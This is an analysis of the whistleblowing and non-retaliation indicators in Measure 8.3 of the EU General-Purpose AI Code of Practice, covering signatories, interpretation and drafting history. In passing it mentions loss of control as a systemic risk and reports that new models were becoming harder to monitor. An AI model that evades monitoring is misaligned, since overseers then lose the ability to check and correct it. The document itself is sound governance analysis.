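# Whistleblowing and Non-Retaliation Commitments in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

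## What is the Code of Practice, and which companies have accepted it?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published it on 10 July 2025 to help them comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Most of the Code concerns documentation, copyright, and how companies test and secure their models, but Measure 8.3 of its Safety and Security chapter concerns the companies' own staff, including those who report dangers to the authorities. The measure's value to a worker depends first on whether the AI Act covers their employer and whether that employer has signed the Code.

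### Models with systemic risk

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. It defines these as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can integrate into their own products (Future of Life Institute, *Article 51*). The models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Grok are all general-purpose models, as the World Internet Conference (2025) noted when the Code came out. A company that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market is a provider. Every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

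Providers whose models carry systemic risk have heavier duties. Article 3(65) of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces, limits the term to risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. For example, the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* says a model could make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, or people could lose control of it.

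Nobody can measure such risks directly, so the law starts with a rough proxy, the amount of computation used to train the model. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong to the systemic-risk class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A computer performing a billion billion of them every second would need almost four months to reach the threshold. The Commission may also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can move the threshold as the technology changes. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that only a handful of companies developed such models in 2024 and that the number might change.

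Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Their broadest duty, and the one most relevant to the treatment of staff, is to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise while a model is still being developed.

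### How the Code fits in

Article 55 has little detail on how a company should assess a risk or when it has mitigated one enough. Codes of practice are meant to supply that detail. Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of codes with concrete commitments or measures, which should be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks. The AI Office may invite providers and national authorities to take part, and civil society organisations, academics and independent experts may support the work. Codes are not legislation. The European Parliament and the member states do not vote on them, and a company that does not sign one has only the duties in the Act.

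Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025, which the Code missed by about ten weeks. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August, the Commission could have imposed common rules of its own, even on companies that would have stayed out of a code. The Commission also judges whether a code covers the legal duties. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, now requires it to take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, where the member states sit. The Commission and the Board have both confirmed that this Code is adequate.

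Independent experts wrote the Code, 13 of them according to the World Internet Conference. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. In a statement on a site run by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the Safety and Security chapter say the Commission had appointed them nine months earlier and describe themselves as experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the process, according to Hill (2025) in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the drafters took comments on successive drafts. The passage on workers who report risks changed considerably between drafts, so a quotation from a draft can't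 be relied on to show what companies later signed.

The finished Code has separately authored chapters on Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter offers practical ways to meet the Act's requirement to have a copyright policy. The Safety and Security chapter describes practices for managing systemic risk and is relevant only to the small number of providers with duties under Article 55.

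That chapter consists of numbered commitments, each containing measures. Commitment 8 covers responsibility inside the company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), Measure 8.1 requires a provider to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks systemic risk, Measure 8.2 requires it to give those people adequate resources, and Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a healthy risk culture. The provider must describe the division of responsibilities in its Framework, the document that sets out how it assesses and reduces systemic risk. Whistleblowing falls under this commitment rather than having a chapter or commitment of its own, so the Code treats it as a matter of good internal management. The Commission's report covers Measure 8.1 in the most depth because it finds the greatest need for clarification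 there.

A provider signs the Code by sending the AI Office a form completed by someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive. It may then rely on the Code to demonstrate that it complies with the Act, and it can withdraw at any time. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, while providers that don't sign must explain how their own measures satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory could follow the Code and still face a claim that it had breached the Act. Under Article 55, only European harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU's standards bodies write at the Commission's request,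 create a legal presumption that a provider has met its obligations, and the Code is not one of those standards.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, about three weeks after the Code appeared, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines on 2 August 2026. For models that were already on the market when the duties began, Hill says the rules become enforceable only after two years, which means August 2027.

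### Signatories and refusals

The Commission keeps a public list of signatories. The table shows companies' signatory status as of 9 September 2026, including some large developers that are not on the list.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signatories of the Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI; also Aleph Alpha, Cohere, IBM, ServiceNow, Black Forest Labs, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, LINAGORA, Pleias, Open Hippo and WRITER |
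| Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |
| Publicly refused to sign | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

The Commission does not mark which of the 21 companies in the first row accepted the Safety and Security chapter. A provider that neither develops a systemic-risk model nor intends to may leave that chapter out. If it does sign the chapter, it has to specify which of its models the measures will cover. A small firm's presence on the list is therefore weak evidence that Measure 8.3 applies to its staff. The companies that matter most for this subject are the developers of the largest models, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

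xAI, the developer of Grok, is the one company that the Commission lists for the Safety and Security chapter alone. It must satisfy the Act's transparency and copyright rules by some other route. For a worker worried about systemic risk the omission makes no difference, since Measure 8.3 is in the chapter that xAI did sign.

Meta, which develops the Llama models, rejected the Code eight days after its publication. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went well beyond what the law required, but he did not single out its provisions on staff. Meta's duties under the AI Act are unchanged, but it has made no promise under Measure 8.3, so a Meta employee would have to look to the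 law and to the company's own policies.

Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not among the published signatories, but this does not prove that they refused to sign. The Commission publishes a signature only if the signatory agrees, and it warns that new names may take time to appear. Still, a company that had signed would have little reason to hide it, because the Commission presents public trust as one of the benefits of signing.

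The list of signatories also changes. In April 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories besides xAI. By September eight small signatories were no longer listed (Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing) and AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission gave no explanation for the changes. None of the large developers left in that period, but any of them could, and its commitment under Measure 8.3 would then end.

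### Whistleblowers and what they know

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger that a person has learned about through work. The report may go to someone inside the organisation, to a public authority or, in some cases, to the press. An engineer who tells the AI Office that her employer concealed a failed safety test is a whistleblower, and so is a contractor who reports the same concern to the company's compliance department.

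Retaliation is harm done to someone because they reported. Dismissal and demotion are the obvious forms, but an employer can also withhold a promotion, let a contract lapse or sue for breach of confidentiality. It is often difficult to prove that the report was the reason, since an employer will rarely say so.

The EU's general whistleblowing law is Directive (EU) 2019/1937, the Whistleblower Directive (here, the Directive). It protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws and obliges member states to prohibit retaliation against them. It also requires most companies with at least 50 workers to set up an internal reporting channel, and member states to designate competent authorities, which are public bodies with the power to receive reports and act on them. The AI Act applies directly across the EU, whereas a directive takes effect mainly through national legislation. Workers in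 Dublin and Paris therefore rely on different statutes, though both statutes must meet the Directive's minimum.

Whistleblowing matters to regulators because the AI Act depends heavily on what providers disclose about themselves. Providers calculate the computation used to determine whether a model crosses the threshold, and they run or commission many of the tests of what it can do. If a test suggests that an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon, the people who ran it know that day. The AI Office may learn of it weeks later in a report that management has approved, or not at all.

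Several advocacy groups made a closely related point in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argued that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and they asked the EU to strengthen public oversight and build the capacity to verify claims about computation and evaluation results. Uuk does not mention whistleblowers in the summary, but they are one of the few sources of information about such claims that a company's management does not control.

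Uuk reports that after safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where the EU had been affected and how they had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Staff on the teams involved would have known some of the answers before the Commission knew to ask.

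An employee's account may be incomplete. An engineer may see one alarming test and miss the later result that explains it, or may not know what safeguards another team has added. Such a report is therefore best treated as a lead. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models itself, but it has to know which ones to look at.

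## What does the Code say about workers who report risks?

Measure 8.3 of the Safety and Security chapter begins with a sentence about what signatories will do, then gives seven examples of a healthy risk culture. It mentions whistleblowers only in the examples. The sixth is about telling workers about the company's whistleblower protection policy, and the seventh is about not retaliating against people who disclose information about systemic risks. How much a signatory has promised whistleblowers therefore depends on how binding the examples are.

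### The promise and the examples

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets two requirements in the opening sentence of its measure on risk culture. Signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture" and will take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for managing systemic risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The chapter uses "will" for requirements, so a signatory that did nothing about its risk culture would break the measure.

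The second undertaking covers only people with a role under Measure 8.1, such as the board committee that oversees systemic risk, the head of research or the chief risk officer. Most engineers have no such role, so for them the commitment depends on what "healthy risk culture" means. The chapter's glossary does not define the phrase, and the seven indicators are the closest thing to a definition.

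| Indicator | What it describes | Whom it names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's Framework clearly | Leadership and staff |
| 2 | People can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them | Nobody in particular |
| 3 | Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment | Staff who assess and mitigate systemic risk |
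| 4 | Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the Framework | Staff |
| 5 | People actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports | Nobody in particular |
| 6 | The company informs workers every year of its whistleblower protection policy and makes the policy readily available | Workers |
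| 7 | The company does not retaliate against people for disclosing information about systemic risks | Any person |

The list is headed "examples of indicators", so each item is just one sign of a healthy culture that a company might offer. The "and/or" before the last item also suggests that a signatory need not show every sign. On the ordinary meaning of these words, a signatory could point to clear communication from its leaders and good survey results, send out no annual notice about whistleblowing, and still keep its promise.

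Measures 8.1 and 8.2 are worded more firmly than Measure 8.3. They introduce their lists with forms of the word "include", which the glossary defines as marking the minimum required. A signatory must therefore provide all four resources listed in Measure 8.2 (staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge). Measure 8.3 has no such word before its list, and it lacks the presumption in Measure 8.1 that a company has fulfilled the measure if it adopts certain arrangements. A company that met all seven indicators in Measure 8.3 could still face questions about its risk culture, and missing one would not automatically be a breach. The Code's third draft was stricter about retaliation and prohibited it in a separate commitment.

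Some indicators are harder to do without than others. A company that runs no anonymous survey may have learned what its staff think in another way, but one that dismissed an engineer for warning the AI Office could hardly call its risk culture healthy, even if it met the other six indicators. Indicator 7 is therefore most useful as evidence against a company. The company might reply that one manager's decision does not define a culture. The wording allows that reply, because signatories undertake to promote a culture and do not guarantee the outcome of each case.

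Signatories can choose how to promote a healthy risk culture, but they must also be able to explain what they have done. The glossary classes measures under Commitment 8 as "governance mitigations", a type of systemic risk mitigation. A signatory's Framework must therefore describe them at a high level, and under Measure 10.1 the signatory must keep track of them, and of key decisions about them, so that it can show the AI Office on request that it adheres to the chapter.

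A company might argue that Measure 1.1 mentions Commitment 8 only in connection with the allocation of responsibility, so an organisation chart would be enough. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, took a broader view in a framework document keyed to the Code, giving the promotion of a healthy risk culture its own heading next to resources and readiness for serious incidents.

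The Code lists a ban on retaliation as an example indicator, but if a company includes the ban in its Framework, it has undertaken to follow it. This is because, under Measure 1.2, signatories implement the processes and measures that their Frameworks outline. Once its model is on the market, the company must also assess its Framework at least every 12 months. The assessment has to cover any instances of non-adherence and the reasons for them, which would include any known case of retaliation.

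Some outside assessors apply the idea of risk culture more strictly than others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) has a criterion for a "strong risk culture" that a framework can meet with a general commitment to building one, or with components such as risk training and safety drills. By that standard, a company could score well without mentioning whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), part of an index that compares AI companies, instead cites indicator 6 as an example of what a healthy risk culture involves. This test is more useful to workers because anyone can check whether a company has published its policy.

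### Official help with interpretation

On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published its study of how companies should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should prioritise. The study applies the usual methods of legal interpretation: the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle of preferring a reading that gives a provision practical effect.

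The study's abstract describes the two undertakings in the opening sentence of Measure 8.3 as requirements. It does not list the seven indicators as requirements, which fits their status as examples, but the omission is weak evidence because an abstract is short. The study compares the whole commitment with best practices in other safety-critical industries and recommends priorities for each measure, though it provides a detailed checklist only for Measure 8.1. The abstract does not specify the priorities for Measure 8.3.

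The study's publication record lists the Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology as the author and names no individual researchers. It describes the study as a legal analysis with practical recommendations and does not present it as formal guidance from the AI Office. This matters because signatories accept, under recital (i) of the chapter, that they must interpret it in accordance with AI Office guidance on the AI Act. A company has good reason to read the study carefully, but the record alone doesn't establish that the company has to follow it.

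Under recital (i), Signatories also recognise that the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks governs how every commitment and measure is interpreted. They accept that interpreting the Code by its purpose is particularly important because AI develops so quickly. Where the wording of Measure 8.3 is unclear, the recital therefore favours the reading that gets information about a danger to someone who can act on it.

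The rule helps to settle what an unclear word means, but using it to turn an example into a minimum requirement would be a stretch when the drafters chose the word "examples". The rule is also limited by the objective in recital (i), which is to control systemic risk. Protecting workers usually serves that objective, because frightened people keep quiet, but a disclosure could also increase a risk, for instance if it included instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards. In that case, the recital would not help the person who made the disclosure.

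### Indicator 6: an annual notice

Indicator 6 is about whether workers know the company's own whistleblower protection policy. It presupposes that the company has one but sets no minimum standard for its contents. A company could match the indicator by circulating its policy every year, even if the policy omitted former employees, did not promise confidentiality or named no public authority.

The notice has to go out every year. Someone who joins a company just after it goes out might wait almost 12 months for the next one, which is presumably why the indicator also involves making the policy readily available. Companies can do this by publishing the policy on their website, but the wording ("such as") allows other methods, and an internal staff page would probably be enough. A public page is better for people who have left the company or who work there through a contractor, because they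 may not be able to see internal pages. It also lets outsiders compare policies.

The indicator refers to "workers", which the glossary does not define. Indicator 4 refers to "staff" and indicator 7 to "any person". It is unclear whether "workers" and "staff" are meant to differ, but "any person" is plainly broader than both. The example on retaliation could therefore cover an external tester who never received the notice.

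The indicator does not mention any channel for reporting to the AI Office, so a company can meet it without telling workers that the AI Office exists. By contrast, under Measure 9.1, which concerns serious incidents, signatories undertake to help users, downstream companies and other third parties report what they know, either to the signatory or to the AI Office and national authorities, by informing them of direct reporting channels where these are available. A company may choose to promote only its own channel under that measure too, but the measure does mention the official route, which Measure 8.3 does not do for the people who built the model.

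In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs described the lack of appropriate whistleblower protection as one of the remaining legal gaps. They recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated channel for AI-related disclosures, allow anonymous communication through it and publicise it. They addressed this recommendation to the AI Office, so it does not require signatories to publicise the channel.

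### Indicator 7: no retaliation

Indicator 7 is longer and more precise, and a person has to satisfy several conditions to come within it.

The first words, "any person", cover employees, former employees, contractors and interns. The person need not live or work in the EU, so the indicator could cover a researcher in San Francisco.

The information must come from work-related activities performed for the signatory. An employee of a testing firm that the signatory has hired would meet this condition, but an independent researcher who found a dangerous flaw while using a public chatbot would not. The wording doesn't clearly require the person who passes on the information to have done the work, so it arguably also covers a lawyer who contacts an authority on an engineer's behalf.

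The information must also be about systemic risks from the signatory's models. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that providers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for any other risks that meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Even a serious complaint about harassment or false accounts would normally fall outside the indicator. The indicator should cover reports about unreleased models, because the chapter's first recital extends risk management to development before a model's release.

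Some of the most useful reports are harder to classify. Suppose an engineer tells the AI Office that her team skipped an evaluation that the company's Framework required. Recital (i) supports treating her report as information about a systemic risk, because companies use evaluations to find out whether such a risk exists. The report is still strictly about a procedure, and the model may turn out to be harmless. The same argument would apply to a concealed security breach or an altered test result.

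The indicator covers a person who has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, even if it turns out to be false. An engineer who reasonably believes an alarming test result and reports it is still covered if a colleague later finds an error in the test, but someone who repeats a baseless rumour is not. The indicator does not consider motive, so a resentful employee with sound evidence also qualifies.

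This condition has a gap because the reasonable belief covers whether the information is true, but not whether the risk is systemic. An engineer might report an accurate test result and be honestly mistaken about how much harm could follow. Read literally, indicator 7 would not cover her if the risk proved too small to be systemic. A reading based on the indicator's purpose would cover her, since few people would report anything if they first had to settle a legal classification that companies and regulators may themselves dispute.

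The recipients are "competent authorities", another term that the glossary leaves out. The better reading is that it covers both the AI Office and national competent authorities. The AI Office supervises these models, and an example about reporting systemic risks would make little sense if it excluded the supervisor. A strict reader could argue that, because Commitment 9 lists the AI Office and national competent authorities separately, indicator 7 would have named the AI Office if the drafters had meant to include it. It is less certain whether the term also covers a regulator outside the EU.

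The Code's description of retaliation is broad. It covers retaliation "in any form", whether the harm is direct or indirect, and mentions dismissing people, demoting them, suing them, giving them poor reviews and making their workplace hostile. These are only examples, so a withheld promotion or a lapsed contract could count too. Including negative evaluations is valuable because an employer can use a poor review to prepare for a dismissal months later, when the connection to the worker's report is less obvious.

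Legal action may be the most important form of retaliation on the list, since AI companies treat much of their research as confidential. A company that sued an engineer for giving test results to a competent authority would be doing what indicator 7 expressly describes as retaliation. The company might rely on recital (d), under which confidentiality obligations survive to the extent that EU law requires. This exception is limited, because EU law does not necessarily require the confidentiality clauses in an employment contract, and the same recital leaves the duties under the Whistleblower Directive untouched.

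The chapter also treats staff as a possible security threat, and its definition of "insider threats" includes hostile operations by disgruntled employees with access to sensitive resources. A security team might suspect theft if it saw an engineer copying test results for the AI Office. The definition requires hostility, so an honest report to an authority should not meet it. But indicator 7 does not specify how much material a person may copy or how they may obtain it, so a company could claim that it was punishing the copying and not the report.

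### Does "publishing" include going to the press?

Indicator 7 refers to a person "publishing or providing information" and, after further describing the information, adds "to competent authorities". That last phrase could apply to both verbs or only to "providing", which matters to anyone thinking of speaking to a journalist.

On the wider reading, publishing information and providing it to competent authorities are separate protected acts, so the indicator would cover an engineer who gave test results to a newspaper as well as one who sent them to the AI Office. On the narrower reading, "to competent authorities" applies to both verbs, so the indicator would not cover the engineer who went to the newspaper.

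The verb "publish" supports the wider reading. People do not normally "publish" something to a regulator, and "providing" would already cover doing so. The Code also uses the word in its usual sense elsewhere. Indicator 6, immediately above, refers to publishing a policy on a website, and Measure 10.2 concerns publishing summaries for the general public.

The grammar gives some support to the narrower reading. Both verbs share the object "information", and in a phrase such as "sending or handing documents to the court" most readers would connect the court with both verbs. The wider reading would also cover a person who published trade secrets or details useful to an attacker without first telling the company or any authority. That is hard to reconcile with the chapter's respect for confidentiality, or with Measure 10.2, which provides for removing sensitive material from companies' public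 summaries. Recital (i) doesn't settle the matter, because publicity can force a company to deal with a neglected danger but can also spread information that makes it worse.

CSET describes the example as a commitment not to retaliate against employees who disclose concerns "to oversight authorities", which matches the narrower reading. This is slight evidence, because CSET's summary is brief, reduces "any person" to employees, and doesn't discuss the word "publishing". The chairs' statement also weakly supports the narrower reading. The chairs wanted people who use an AI Office channel to have the same rights as people who report through national channels, including options for public disclosure. They would have had less reason to ask for this if they believed indicator 7 already protected anyone who went public, although they were asking for legal rights, which a voluntary code cannot create.

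The wider reading follows the word more closely, but the narrower one fits better with the rest of the chapter. Without guidance from the AI Office on this point, a worker would be unwise to rely on the wider reading. The indicator covers giving the information to a competent authority under either reading.

### Raising concerns inside the company

An engineer with a worrying test result will often tell a manager before considering going to an authority. Indicators 2, 4 and 5 concern this earlier stage. Under indicator 2, a company lets people openly challenge decisions about systemic risk, so that they can object to a release in a meeting without making a formal complaint. Indicator 5 applies to formal complaints and is met when people use the internal channels and the company responds appropriately.

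Indicator 4, an anonymous survey, provides a check on the others. A company may send its policy to every worker, but some may never open the email. The survey can reveal this by asking whether workers know where to take a concern. It can also help explain the number of reports. If nobody has used the internal channel for a year, there may have been nothing to report, or people may have been afraid to use it. Asking whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns helps distinguish between these explanations.

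The survey's value depends on how the company runs it, because the indicator doesn't specify how many staff must feel comfortable, require an outsider to conduct the survey or oblige the company to publish the results. Members of a small safety team may also doubt that their answers are anonymous. A high average across thousands of employees could hide fear within a team of 20 that tests the most dangerous capabilities. Results for the relevant teams would be more informative, provided the company could report them without identifying anyone.

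These indicators also matter because indicator 7 does not expressly protect people who report only inside the company. If a company dismissed an engineer after she complained to her manager but before she contacted an authority, the wording of indicator 7 would not cover her. She could reasonably argue that the dismissal showed a flaw in the company's risk culture, because the company did not allow challenge (indicator 2) or act appropriately on internal reports (indicator 5), but neither indicator explicitly protects her job.

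## How did the wording change between the drafts and the final Code?

The drafters began work in October 2024, after months of public argument over how AI companies treat staff who leave or object. In May, the news site Vox had reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company told former employees that it would not enforce the clauses. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, because it focuses on illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were still unregulated. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risk, to provide an anonymous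 way of reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to retaliate against people who went public once other routes had failed.

Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements that July, according to the Future of Life Institute. Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed the letter, later chaired one of the Code's working groups, but the group on company governance, chaired by Marietje Schaake, handled whistleblowing. The whistleblowing provision went through four versions in eight months.

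| Text | Form | Channels and notices | Retaliation | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, Measure 19 (14 November 2024) | Commitment | Whistleblowing channels; notice of an AI Office mailbox, if one operates | Not mentioned; "appropriate" protections | "Covered persons" |
| Second draft, Commitment 18 (19 December 2024) | Commitment above 50 employees, encouragement below | The Directive's channels and deadlines; notice of the mailbox | All forms, as under the Directive | "Covered persons" |
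| Third draft, Commitment II.13 (11 March 2025) | Commitment for signatories of any size | Annual notice of the mailbox, if one exists | None for telling the AI Office or national authorities about systemic risks | "Any worker" |
| Final Code, Measure 8.3 (10 July 2025) | Two examples of a healthy risk culture | Annual notice of the company's own policy | None "in any form" for informing competent authorities about systemic risks | "Any person" with information from work for the signatory |

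### The first two drafts

Under Measure 19 of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), signatories would set up whistleblowing channels, protect "covered persons and activities" appropriately, and tell employees about an AI Office mailbox for whistleblower complaints if one was operational. The draft did not define a covered person or appropriate protection. Measures were the top level of promise in the first draft, a place later taken by commitments, so Measure 19 ranked higher than the final Code's Measure 8.3.

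The drafters cited Article 87 of the AI Act above the measure as its legal basis. Under that article, the Directive applies to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. They then asked for comments on which parts of the Directive the Code should highlight or clarify, and whether additional whistleblowing measures might help companies assess and mitigate systemic risk. The second question went beyond the Directive and resembled the complaint in the right-to-warn letter, since a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken a rule.

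The comments that came back mostly pulled the text towards the Directive. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), a variety of stakeholders wanted the Code to repeat the Directive's most important obligations. Commitment 18 duly listed them:

- secure and confidential internal channels for written and oral reports
- an impartial person or department to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months
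- proper records that respect confidentiality and data protection
- clear information about internal and external reporting
- protection from all forms of retaliation, including dismissal, demotion and harassment

This list added little for a company that the Directive already covered. The six proposed key performance indicators (KPIs), meant to show whether a signatory was keeping its commitment, would have added more. They included a documented policy allowing employees to report anonymously, awareness initiatives at least once a year, and an anonymous channel for concerns about models with systemic risk. A signatory would also have recorded how many AI-related reports it received, by type of concern, and how long it took to respond and act. Under a separate documentation measure, it would have kept evidence, which the AI Office could request, of its whistleblower policy and of having told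 employees about it.

The drafters labelled these KPIs "potential" and warned that all the KPIs in the draft were preliminary. Still, they would have given the AI Office figures to ask for. For example, a company with 2,000 employees and no reports in three years would have had to show that record, and the AI Office could have asked about it.

Commitment 18 also paraphrased the Directive's threshold of 50 workers inaccurately. It applied to signatories with "more than 50 employees" and encouraged those with "less than 50" to adopt a reduced version, so a company with exactly 50 employees was in neither group. The draft encouraged small companies to send the mailbox notice at least annually but set no interval for large ones.

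### One sentence in the third draft

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced a more streamlined structure, with 16 commitments for providers of systemic-risk models. Commitment II.13, "Non-retaliation protections", was a single sentence with no measures under it. Signatories would not retaliate against any worker who gave the AI Office or, as appropriate, national competent authorities information about systemic risks from the signatories' models. They would also tell workers at least once a year about any AI Office mailbox for such information.

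The drafters removed the commitment to set up internal channels, the deadlines and the duty to keep evidence of a whistleblower policy. They also removed KPIs from the whole Code. They had told stakeholders not to expect KPIs in the final version in the document setting out the third draft's commitments, which the European Commission published separately.

The drafters explained their reasons in a note below the commitment in the draft's full Safety and Security section. Stakeholders had worried that a summary of the Directive could differ from the Directive itself and leave companies unsure which wording to follow. Several small companies and civil society organisations still wanted the Code to mention the Directive. As a compromise, the European Commission's third draft moved the list of duties, almost word for word, into "potential material" for a recital. There, the list described existing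 legal requirements and was no longer a promise by signatories.

The note also addressed stakeholders' fear that the Directive would not cover providers with fewer than 50 employees. Small companies can develop very capable models, so the drafters derived what they called a "modest" non-retaliation requirement from Article 55(1)(b), the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and applied it to signatories of every size.

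The third draft's new legal basis changed which reports the promise covered. Measure 19 and Commitment 18 rested on Article 87, which concerns infringements. Under Commitment II.13, a worker needed only information about a systemic risk and did not have to show that anyone had broken the law. On this point the third draft, though the shortest, was closest to what the letter's signatories had asked for in June 2024. It was weaker than the second draft on procedure but, for some workers, protected a broader range of reports.

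The sentence did not cover people who complained only to a manager or anyone who did not count as a "worker". It also did not require workers to believe what they reported. Read literally, it would have protected a worker who knowingly gave the AI Office false information, which a company could fairly have objected to.

### From commitment to example

The third draft already had a measure on risk culture, II.10.3, which listed five signs of a healthy one. These included active use of internal reporting channels and anonymous surveys about speaking up. The final Code dropped Commitment II.13 and added reworked versions of its two promises to the end of that list, as indicators 6 and 7. The draft's ban on retaliation thus became an example of a healthy risk culture.

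The drafters also rewrote the ban. They changed "any worker" to "any person" and listed forms of retaliation where the earlier text had only the verb "retaliating". They added "publishing" to "providing" as something a person might do with information. They also narrowed the ban by adding conditions about work-related information and reasonable belief. Much of this vocabulary resembles the Directive's, so the drafters were still borrowing from the law after they stopped summarising it in March.

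The addition of "publishing" modestly supports reading indicator 7 as covering disclosures to the press. "Providing" already covered reports to an authority in the third draft, so the drafters presumably added "publishing" to cover something else, though they may only have been careless.

In all three drafts, companies were to tell workers about a mailbox at the AI Office. Under indicator 6 of the final Code, they instead tell workers about their own whistleblower protection policy, and the notice no longer mentions the official route. The drafters may have seen no point in advertising a mailbox that might not exist, but keeping the drafts' condition, "if such a mailbox exists", would have solved that problem.

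None of the four versions mentions non-disparagement agreements, the issue that started the argument in 2024. Indicator 7 comes closest because it counts legal action as retaliation, but it does not cover a clause that frightens a former employee into silence without any legal action.

The rest of the risk-culture measure became weaker in one respect and stricter in another. The final text replaced the third draft's mention of rewards for flagging systemic risks internally with a general reference to incentives and to the independence of risk staff. But it also removed a provision that would have presumed a company's risk culture to be healthy if the company followed certain international risk-management standards or one part of a framework from the US standards agency NIST.

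### Does the law explain the retreat?

One explanation is that a whistleblowing commitment was outside the drafters' remit from the start, and they gradually corrected the mistake. A code under Article 56 exists to spell out the duties of model providers in Articles 53 and 55, and neither article covers whistleblowing. Article 87 already applies the Directive without a code.

A provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with its duties under Articles 53 and 55, and a promise based on Article 87 would not have helped it do so. Commitment 18 referred to signatories' "obligations under Article 87", although those obligations come from the Directive and the national laws that implement it. Recital (d) of the final chapter keeps the two separate, leaving duties under the Directive untouched and no longer listing them.

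But the limit is not strict enough to support the argument. Under Article 56(2), the AI Office and the AI Board aim for codes that cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, which seems to set a minimum. The first draft's preamble also described the Code as guidance on those two articles, yet the draft still included Measure 19. Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties, so a promise in the Code would not have duplicated it during that year.

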